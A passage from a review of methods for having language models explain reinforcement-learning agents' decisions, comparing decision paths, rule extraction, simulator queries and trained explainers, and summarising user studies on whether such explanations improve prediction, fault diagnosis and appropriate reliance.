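The paths were worse than past behaviour at revealing where an agent was going. For Search agents one step from their destination, explanations from paths named the right room 70 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for those from past behaviour. The paper's summary mentions only long-term Rescue goals as an exception to the paths' advantage, but its table also shows this one. Paths also gave little help in predicting the next action when the current action completed a goal, because the questions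 on the path concern the goal just reached. For Rescue agents in that situation, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in 40 percent of cases with paths, compared with 75 percent with past behaviour.

The 2023 paper compares hallucinations, meaning false statements or unfounded assumptions, across the three inputs, using 30 explanations for each. Explanations based on decision paths contained significantly fewer hallucinations than those based on past states and actions or on the observation alone. The rates are mostly plotted rather than stated, but *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), another version of the paper, reports that half of the explanations based on past states and actions contained some hallucination. These were sometimes worse than explanations from the observation alone, because the LLM made more cautious claims when it had no evidence about the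 agent's behaviour. Extra evidence can therefore make an explanation less accurate if the LLM can't interpret it properly. A bare list of attributions might well have that effect, but none of these studies tested one.

In *Understanding Your Agent*, 40 participants gave 1,106 judgements on pairs of explanations. They preferred explanations from paths to template sentences and to explanations from past behaviour. They did not prefer an expert's explanations to those from paths. Hallucinations in the explanations from past behaviour made no significant difference to their choices.

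The 2025 study had 29 participants, all from a university, and also asked them to predict the agent's next move. Explanations from paths led to significantly better predictions than no explanation, template sentences or explanations from past behaviour, and there was no significant difference from an expert's explanations. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times higher, depending on the comparison. (The main text and the appendix assign the three odds ratios to different comparisons, so it's unclear which is which.)

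But this time participants liked the explanations based on past behaviour about as much as those based on paths, and liked the expert's explanations more. Some said in interviews that an explanation that didn't match this agent could still be valid for another. Participants also couldn't reliably spot hallucinations. Their preferences reflected how plausible the explanations seemed, while the prediction task came closer to measuring what an explanation of this particular agent should achieve.

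There are two reasons for caution before recommending paths over attributions. First, the agents in the 2025 paper's accuracy tests followed hand-written rules. This gave the researchers a known correct answer to grade against, which most studies of faithfulness lack. But a tree can copy "explore all rooms first" much more easily than it can copy a neural network that balances eight continuous quantities, and Zhang and colleagues expect the method to suit high-level behaviour better than velocity commands. Second, no condition gave GPT-4 attributions.

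### Turning the explanation into a policy

If an explanation gives the conditions for an action, a program should be able to follow it, and Terra and colleagues test their template sentences this way. They take 10,000 recorded steps of a trained DQN agent and replace each number in the state with a level such as "low" or "high". For each action, they group similar states, keep the most common ones, and use the levels those states share as the explanation's conditions.

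To convert the rules back into a policy, the program weights each condition for an action by how often the agent took that action when the condition held. In a new state, it adds up the weights of the matching conditions for each action and takes the action with the highest total. If no condition matches, it uses the nearest one. Terra and colleagues can then measure fidelity, here the share of recorded states in which the rules give the same action as the agent, and use the rules to play the game.

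On Lunar Lander, the rules did badly. With two levels per feature, they chose the same action as the agent in 41 percent of states, averaged over the settings tried. The average was 49 percent when a small decision tree set the boundary between "low" and "high", and 34 percent when the boundary was the median. The rules' average total reward was negative, whereas a solved episode earns at least 200 points. Hayes and Shah's older method, converted into rules in the same way, matched the agent about as often but had a lower average reward.

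Results were better in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill and the state has only position and velocity. With five levels per feature, the rules matched the agent in 92 percent of states, or 94 percent after further adjustment of the boundaries. Following them got the car to the top in some episodes. Across all four environments, going from two levels to five raised average fidelity from 75 percent to 80, but it also lengthened the average explanation from 15 conditions to 20, which is a lot for a person to keep in mind.

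Rules can agree with the agent in most states and still earn little reward, and rules with lower fidelity can earn more than rules with higher fidelity. In CartPole, two-level rules agreed with the agent in 73 percent of states but earned only 17 percent of the highest reward recorded there, presumably because pushing the wrong way in about one state out of four is enough to drop the pole. In a simulation of mobile-phone antennas, a rule set with 70 percent fidelity earned 10.88 points, while one with 80 percent fidelity earned 10.10 (the DQN agent earned 11.08). A high reward therefore shows that the rules are a decent policy, but not that they describe the agent.

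Fidelity is the better measure of the two, and it doesn't depend on readers' taste. But it covers only recorded states, where features tend to change together. If a lander is always low when it is slow, rules about height can match a policy that responds only to speed. The program also has exact boundaries for "high" and "low", so it has a better chance of matching the agent than someone who has only the sentence.

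These results don't measure how well an LLM writes explanations, because the sentences come from a template. But they provide a test that researchers could apply to LLM text. "It brakes when it falls fast near the ground" can become a rule once someone sets thresholds for "fast" and "near", whereas even a correct statement of IG values can't, because it doesn't specify when the policy acts.

### Letting the LLM question a simulator

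A simulator can show what would have happened if the situation had been different. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system in which an LLM chooses which alternatives to simulate. The LLM can add a vehicle to a traffic scene, remove one, change how one behaves from a certain moment on, or look up what a vehicle was doing. After each simulation, it receives what happened and the resulting rewards, and revises its explanation. It can run up to ten rounds, though most LLMs stopped earlier.

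In one scene, a vehicle moves to the left lane after another car cuts in front of it and slows down to turn right. GPT-4.1 without the simulator wrote that the other car had moved ahead, "creating space" for the change. With AXIS, it wrote that the vehicle changed lanes to avoid slowing down behind the other car. Removing the other car and rerunning the scene directly tests whether that car mattered. FAX's state edits do something similar for a single state, but they don't follow the consequences over time as AXIS does.

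However, the two kinds of simulation support different claims. Suppose someone overrides the lander's policy and leaves the engine off, and the craft crashes. This shows that firing prevented a crash, but not that the policy fired for that reason, since a policy that fires at random would also have prevented it. Learning what the policy responds to requires changing the situation while leaving the policy in control, as AXIS does when it removes another vehicle. An LLM that has just been given a description of a crash is likely to write that the policy fired "to avoid a crash", whether or not that was the reason.

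Gyevnár and colleagues tested five LLMs on ten driving scenes. Claude 3.5 graded correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing each explanation with an expert's account of the causes. It also used the explanations to predict the vehicle's goal and next action:

| LLM | Correctness, alone → AXIS | Goal prediction, alone → AXIS | Action prediction, alone → AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
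| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |

The paper reports that AXIS produced relative gains of at least 7.7 percent in perceived correctness and 23 percent in goal prediction for four LLMs. The smallest improvement in goal prediction is about 14 percentage points, and each score has a standard error of about 10 points, so a single row of the table is weak evidence. The correctness scores in the table imply gains of roughly 7 to 20 percent. Predictions of the next action got worse for three of the five LLMs. With no explanation, Claude correctly predicted 56 percent of goals and 53 percent of actions, better than with several of the explanations.

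The comparison also favours AXIS. AXIS produces an explanation after every round, and the table uses the one that Claude scored highest for preference and correctness combined. This selection raises the correctness score that the table reports. The LLM alone had no series of drafts to choose from. A fair test would use AXIS's final explanation, which is what a user would see.

Claude's correctness grade comes closer to measuring faithfulness than a rating of how satisfying the text is, because Claude can check the explanation against the expert's account. The grade is only as good as that account, and the paper rightly calls it *perceived* correctness. The preference ratings seem to measure plausibility, though by an odd standard. Claude marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which people might find superfluous.

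AXIS did poorly on scenes in which another driver behaved irrationally. The LLMs assumed that everybody followed the rules of the road, so they never simulated the irrational behaviour that would have explained the scene. An LLM's prior knowledge therefore affects which tests it chooses as well as what it writes. The vehicles in these experiments planned their routes by search and had no learned policy, so it is still unknown how well AXIS would explain one. The experiments compared AXIS only with an LLM that had no simulator and with giving no explanation, so again there was no comparison with attributions.

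### Better reasoning from the same evidence

Another option is to keep the same evidence and change the explainer. Belouadah and colleagues (2025) compare three ways to do this. Chain-of-thought prompting has the LLM write out intermediate steps before it answers, tree search has it develop several lines of reasoning and pursue the most promising, and fine-tuning trains it further on examples. More careful reasoning could well keep the LLM from reversing a sign or forgetting the reference state, but it can't recover information missing from the prompt. For example, the IG values don't show whether the small lander's score is cut off at zero. Tree search also needs a way to score its candidates, and if another LLM scores them, the search will find the most plausible explanation, which may not be the most accurate.

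Fine-tuning is different in principle because the training examples can contain information about the policy, which makes the choice of reward important. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reward an explanation if a reader could work out the policy's decision from it. Their explainer sees the situation leading up to a decision but not the decision itself, so it can't simply state the action and add a justification.

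Three other LLMs act as readers. Each receives the situation and the explanation and assigns a probability to every possible action. In an invented example, a lander's policy fires an engine, and a reader initially gives that action a probability of 0.4. The probability rises to 0.7 after "the craft is falling fast" and drops to 0.6 after "and it is tilting", so the two statements earn rewards of +0.3 and −0.1. The explainer also gets a reward at the end if the predicted action is right.

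The readers make mistakes, so Yang and colleagues don't use their probabilities directly. They train a *rectified flow*, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples of some kind, here into readers' verdicts. Let z₀ be a list of random numbers and z₁ a reader's actual probabilities. Training takes points on the straight line between them,

zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + t z₁

and teaches the network to predict the direction z₁ − z₀ from zₜ, the situation and the explanation. Afterwards, one can start from new noise and follow the predicted directions to a verdict. The reward is the average score of the true action over such verdicts. Training uses only cases where the reader LLM picked the right action, in the hope that the network will generalize to explanations that the reader misjudged.

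The mathematical argument for this assumes that an LLM reader's verdict equals a human verdict plus Gaussian noise. Yang and colleagues prove that the flow can largely cancel the readers' noise if it starts from noise of about the same size. The size of the real noise is unknown, so this depends on a reasonable guess. A bigger worry is that errors shared by all readers don't look like random noise. If every reader expects a lander to brake near the ground, averaging will preserve that expectation. Even where the theorem applies, it brings the reward closer to human verdicts, which doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the policy.

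In a StarCraft benchmark, GPT-4o inferred the right action from 76 percent of the trained explainer's texts. The figure was 64 percent when the explainer was trained with the readers' raw probabilities as the reward, 72 percent for the best other training methods, and 46 percent for texts by o3-mini, which had no training on the task. Hiding explicit mentions of the action lowered the trained explainer's figure only to 74 percent, so its texts did more than name the answer. In a test on mathematics questions, people given the explanations chose correctly 89 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the best alternative tested. That test had 45 participants and three samples each, and it is weak evidence about game-playing policies.

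This reward usefully pushes the explainer to learn what the policy actually does, even when that is odd. If a cloud controller removes machines under heavy load, an explainer that describes what a sensible controller would do gets no reward. But the reward only measures whether the text leads readers to the right action in the original state, not whether the stated reason is right. If a policy fires because of the craft's height and the text cites its speed, every reader may still infer "fire", and the explainer gets full marks. Testing the reason would require changed states, such as the same craft at a lower speed. Yang and colleagues compare their method with other ways of training or prompting an LLM, none of which uses attributions.

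Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (May 2026) explain language models rather than control policies. They describe in words a model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes a text, and are rewarded for reconstructing those numbers from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the words carry information about what was inside the network, which no preference rating can show. It doesn't guarantee that every sentence is true in its ordinary meaning, because a false sentence may not harm the reconstruction, and a description could in principle convey information through odd word choices that a human reader would misunderstand. Good reconstruction also doesn't establish that the network used the described information to produce its output. Testing that would require changing the activations and observing the effect.

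### Choosing among them

The methods answer different questions, which is a more useful basis for choosing than their scores:

| Method | Access needed | Question answered | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG attributions | The network's gradients | How much did each feature add to the score, compared with a reference state? | Dozens of gradients per decision | The LLM adds thresholds or aims that the numbers don't contain |
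| Decision path | A policy that can run on new states; named features | Under what conditions does a simple copy act this way? | One tree per policy, one LLM call per explanation | The copy acts alike for other reasons |
| Rules | Recorded states and actions | When does the policy usually take this action? | Grouping the records, with little computation | Rough categories and long lists |
| Simulator queries | The policy and a simulator | What would happen if something were different? | Up to ten simulations, with two LLM calls for each | The LLM doesn't think of the right test |
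| Trained explainer | Many recorded decisions and LLM readers | Which action fits this situation, and what argues for it? | Training an LLM and a reward model | A wrong reason for the right action |

For a question like "when does it brake?", a path or a rule is a more direct answer than a list of attributions, provided someone has measured how well the copy matches the policy.

It isn't known whether an LLM explains a policy better from any of this evidence than from attributions, since none of these studies gave the same LLM both. FAX comes closest, but its raw tool output mixed SHAP values with counterfactuals. The search-and-rescue agents would suit such a comparison. One could train a network to imitate the Search agent until the two agree almost everywhere, then give GPT-4 or a newer LLM either the network's IG values or its decision path. One could then count how often the LLM still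 writes that the agent is hurrying to a victim.

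## Do these explanations help people understand an agent?

People can get better at predicting an agent without liking its explanations any more, as happened with decision paths in the study with 29 participants. "Helpful" therefore has several meanings, and studies with people have mostly measured four outcomes:

| Outcome | Question about the lander | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Is the explanation clear and useful? | Ratings |
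| Prediction | What will the craft do next? | Share of correct predictions |
| Finding the cause of a failure | Why did it crash? | Share of correct diagnoses |
| Appropriate reliance | Should I let it land or take over? | How often people follow the agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong |

A reader can rate "it braked because it was falling fast near the ground" highly without knowing anything else about the lander. To predict what the craft does at twice the height, the reader also needs to know what height counts as near the ground. To find out why it crashed, the reader needs evidence that something went wrong, which a sensible-sounding reason can hide. To rely on the agent appropriately, an operator must be able to tell its good decisions from its bad ones. If the lander decides well 70 percent of the time and its explanations persuade the operator to accept every decision,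 the operator may be very satisfied with the explanations but will miss every error.

People can also predict what an agent will do without being able to diagnose the cause. For example, an engineer who has watched the cloud controller for a week may well predict that it will remove a machine under heavy load without knowing why.

### Saliency maps and non-experts

The first studies gave people attributions as pictures, without an LLM or IG. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested 124 people with no AI training, using a simple strategy game, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). At each decision, the agent had to attack one of four objects on a map. For each action, it estimated a separate Q-value for each of six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts, and "reward bars" displayed these values. Saliency maps showed how much the values changed when the researchers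 altered a property of an object, such as its health.

One group saw only the game, one also saw the maps, one also saw the bars, and one saw the game with both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the attack and then saw what the agent did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent makes decisions.

People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. Across all groups, the reward bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012) and the saliency maps only a marginal one (p = 0.086). Part of the gain from the bars may come from people repeating what the display showed them. One of the four basic points in the marking scheme was that the agent maximizes its score, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned this had seen the bars, which show predicted scores.

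Predictions did not improve over the session in any group. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group beat the 25 percent expected from guessing. At three other decisions, the group given both explanations did worst and the group given none did best. The group given both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

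The agent was also faulty in that it predicted large penalties for hitting its own side, even for many actions that attacked enemies. Only 8 of the 124 participants noticed this, and all 8 had seen the reward bars. The maps helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 who noticed, 10 had seen the maps.

A survey of 31 students in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* suggests that saliency maps can help people spot an agent's faults. The students watched two *Breakout* agents that played almost identically, although one had learned to rely on "hint pixels" that the researchers had added to the screen. After watching plain videos, 68 percent thought this agent mainly used the ball, but after seeing saliency maps, 68 percent named the hint pixels. The survey had no control group, and the maps highlighted the hint pixels directly, but an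 engineer may need that kind of help to notice an input that shouldn't matter. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found saliency maps no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting a *Pac-Man* agent's moves.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) asked whether it matters more to show attributions or to choose the right moments to show in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*. They trained three *Ms. Pac-Man* agents with different rewards. The first was rewarded with the ordinary score, the second earned points only for power pills, and the third received an extra penalty whenever a ghost ate it. The 133 participants watched short video summaries of the agents. Two groups saw randomly sampled moments, and two saw moments when the choice of action mattered a lot because the actions' Q-values differed greatly. One group of each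 kind also saw saliency maps overlaid on the video.

People who saw the important moments were significantly better at naming the objects that mattered to each agent, and they were more satisfied. Without maps, they were also significantly better at choosing which of two agents should play for them. Adding maps did not significantly change any of these results, though there was a trend towards improved written descriptions when maps accompanied the important moments.

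Huber and colleagues report that most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. One participant didn't know whether to prefer an AI that looked around the whole board or one that focused on a small area. A list of numbers for the lander has the same problem, because "speed +3" doesn't show whether relying on speed is good. The result also suggests that explaining ten well-chosen decisions could help more than improving the explanation of step 140.

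### Stories about classifiers

Text might make attributions easier to read. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* distinguishes descriptions, which restate the scores in prose, from narratives, which link the features and the decision by cause and effect.

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues compared SHAP plots of classifiers with "SHAPstories", which GPT-4 wrote from the same values. In the main test, 68 lay participants played the part of a bank employee and answered four questions with a story and the same four with a plot, each time about a different applicant:

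| Question | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two features affect the model's decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the story or plot? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan? (correct = same as the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The largest is probably less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4 was prompted to end each story with a summary, so participants could match one summary to another. The gain was 16 percentage points on the second question, which is closer to a prediction task. Stories had no effect on whether people made the same decision as the model. Since every question concerned a different applicant, some of the differences may also come from the applicants rather than the stories.

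Satisfaction was much higher than these scores. In a separate survey, 66 lay participants found the stories convincing in 93 percent of cases. Among 36 data scientists, only 39 percent felt more confident in their own understanding with a story, but 92 percent expected stories to make a general audience more confident.

The study also shows that a story can be convincing even when it is based on little evidence. For photographs that a classifier had mislabelled, 82 people compared their own explanation with one by GPT-4. They found GPT-4's at least as convincing 75 percent of the time when it was given the part of the image that had changed the classifier's answer, and 67 percent of the time when it was given only the picture and the wrong label. Convincing stories can also contain errors. In one of the published credit stories, the applicant lives in their own house, although the table of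 features lists the housing as rented.

Lay readers may be bad at noticing such errors. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues had 20 people compare GPT-written answers with template answers about a loan model and a diabetes model. The answers drew on SHAP values, counterfactuals, similar cases or background texts. Experts judged the GPT answers less factually accurate than the templates, while lay people judged them more accurate. But the raters within each group hardly agreed with one another about accuracy. Even among the three most consistent raters in each group, agreement was 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for lay people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So accuracy ratings are a weak substitute for checking the text against the numbers.

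### Following wrong advice

The most worrying evidence is about reliance. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to decide on ten loan applications each. Participants first decided alone, then could change their decisions after seeing advice from an AI system that was right in 70 percent of cases. A control group saw only the advice. Other groups could also look up explanations on a dashboard, through a scripted chat, or by asking a chatbot built on GPT-4. All the explanations came from the same five sources: SHAP values, counterfactuals, a decision path, a tool for trying out changed applications, and plots of each feature's general effect.

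| Average per participant | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when only they were right | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |

(A fifth group, whose scripted chat took up the reasons people had given for their first decision, did about as well as the other scripted-chat group.)

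Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People corrected more of their own mistakes but gave up more of their own correct answers. Those who used the GPT-4 chat kept only 11 percent of the correct answers that the AI contradicted, significantly fewer than those who used the dashboard. The chat users spent 62 minutes on the study on average, compared with 22 for the control group, so rushing was not the problem.

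People who used the GPT-4 chat also understood the model less well than those who used the dashboard or the scripted chats. He and colleagues compared the three features each person considered most important with the SHAP ranking, and the match was significantly worse for the GPT-4 chat. The groups that received explanations rated them about equally useful. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which access to explanations makes people believe they understand a system better than they do.

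The 11 percent figure is limited evidence. The AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications, so each person's figure rests on at most three cases. The researchers added the GPT-4 group later and had not preregistered it. The advice also concerned single loan decisions rather than a policy's actions. Still, an operator deciding whether to take over from the lander faces a similar choice with less time to think, and it would be optimistic to expect fluent explanations to work better there.

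### What text about policies has achieved

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, a system that summarizes an agent's recorded experience and has had a fairly large test with people. A program turns observations and actions into short captions, and GPT-4-turbo summarizes the captions from 50 episodes. The system does not use feature attributions. In the test, the agents had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid world. One was well trained, one could see only nearby squares, and one acted at random.

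The 192 participants watched two minutes of an agent's behaviour and then rated a SySLLM text and a video of selected highlights. The text got higher ratings on all eight measures, and 75.5 percent of participants preferred it. Each participant then received either a text or a highlight video and had to pick the matching agent from three short clips. Both groups did better than guessing, with no significant difference between them on any of the three questions. The earlier version of the paper, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), reports that the small differences did not all favour the same format. For the agent with limited sight, readers of the text were significantly more confident than viewers of the video, but not significantly more accurate.

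Some participants liked the text captions because they explained *why* the agent acted as it did. One believed the captions revealed the "code that the agent is using", such as a rule to always turn right at a wall. But the captions, like any log of behaviour, can only show that the agent usually turns right at walls. The preference for text could partly reflect this misunderstanding.

Images have produced the clearest improvement in people's ability to find the causes of failure. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) explains agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change after an action. The explanation starts from the action the user expected. The world model predicts the state that action would have led to, and a second network, trained on the same experience in reverse, works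 backwards from there to a state in which the agent would have taken the action. The user sees a picture of that state next to the real one.

In the test, 70 people watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee because someone had tampered with its surroundings. To name the cause, they picked one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

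| What had changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| An essential object was in another place | 86% | 33% |
| An essential object was obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| An essential object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

People who saw the pictures took no more time. They also reported more satisfaction and less mental effort, so in this study satisfaction and diagnosis improved together.

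However, the set-up suited the method. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained the agents on a single fixed layout, so a picture of what the agent expected was roughly a picture of the room before the tampering. Finding the cause was similar to spotting the difference between two images. They also made sure that one of the four snapshots showed the moment when the agent first went wrong. In practice, someone would have to find that moment. The comparison group had no explanation at all, so the result doesn't show that the pictures help more than attributions or text. People who saw the pictures also trusted the agent more, although it had failed in every scenario. It is unknown whether they would have relied on it at the right times.

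Explanations given during a task face the further difficulty that people are busy. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people cook with an agent in a version of the game *Overcooked*. The agent has a top-level policy that picks a subtask and lower-level policies that carry it out. A template turned the chosen subtask into a sentence such as "I want to put onion in pot". The method used no attributions or LLM, and each sentence accurately reported the current subtask.

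Players without explanations averaged 125 points and players with explanations averaged 114, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.14). Players who heard the sentences improved fastest from session to session, followed by those who read them, but these differences weren't significant either. Several people in the text group didn't notice the sentences until the later sessions. The agent sometimes switched subtasks halfway through, so a sentence that was true when it appeared could mislead the player moments later. Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that the study was too small to detect medium-sized effects. Most players were also experienced gamers. The study therefore gives no evidence of a benefit and only weak evidence against one.

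### A chart or a text from the same attributions?

None of these studies gives some people a chart of a policy's attributions and others an LLM's text about the same numbers. SHAPstories comes closest, but for a credit model, and the Crafter test had no human readers. For a lander, the comparison would need at least five groups:

| What participants see | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| State and action only | Shows what people can work out for themselves |
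| A chart of signed attributions, with the reference state | Tests the numbers without prose |
| Template sentences with the same numbers | Tests words without an LLM's additions |
| LLM text written from the same numbers | Tests the method in question |
| LLM text written without the numbers | Shows what the LLM's prior knowledge achieves alone |

If the two kinds of LLM text helped people equally, the attributions would have added nothing to their understanding. The LLM would be unnecessary for this purpose if template sentences helped as much as the LLM text based on attributions.

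The study should include policies with planted faults and have all participants predict actions in the same set of new states. Some participants should also decide when to take over from the policy, in cases that include enough bad decisions to measure whether people catch them. If the true shares of correct predictions were 50 and 65 percent and each person made one prediction, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would require about 170 people per group. More predictions per person would reduce that number, but less than proportionally, because answers from the same person aren't independent.

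### Developers, operators and affected people

Developers have the best case for using attributions, because they can run the policy and use the numbers for exploration, as Atrey and colleagues advise. The students who spotted the hint pixels had much the same task as a developer looking for a suspicious input. The data scientists' answers suggest that many developers can probably do without a narrative explanation, and a chart showing the reference state and the sign of each attribution leaves less room for invented reasons. An LLM might save developers time by sorting through thousands of decisions, but they should be able to see the numbers behind each sentence it writes.

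For an operator, the important outcome is reliance, and no study here shows that attributions or LLM text improve it. The loan study suggests that a chatbot could make it worse. Before an operator starts working with an agent, it seems more useful to show how the agent behaves in situations where its choice matters, including some where it fails. Showing people a selection of such situations helped them choose the better agent in Huber and colleagues' study. During the work, a warning that the policy has entered an unfamiliar state may be more useful than a reason for every action, though none of these studies tested such a warning.

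The people affected by a policy are the least able to check an explanation of it. Someone whose phone connection slows down because a policy gave the capacity to others can't run the policy or inspect its inputs. Clear text can help them understand the stated reasons, if the results for credit decisions apply here too. It doesn't help them judge whether those reasons are true, so whoever operates the policy has to check the text before sending it. Many will also want to know what would have led to a different decision, and someone has to run the policy on changed states to find out.
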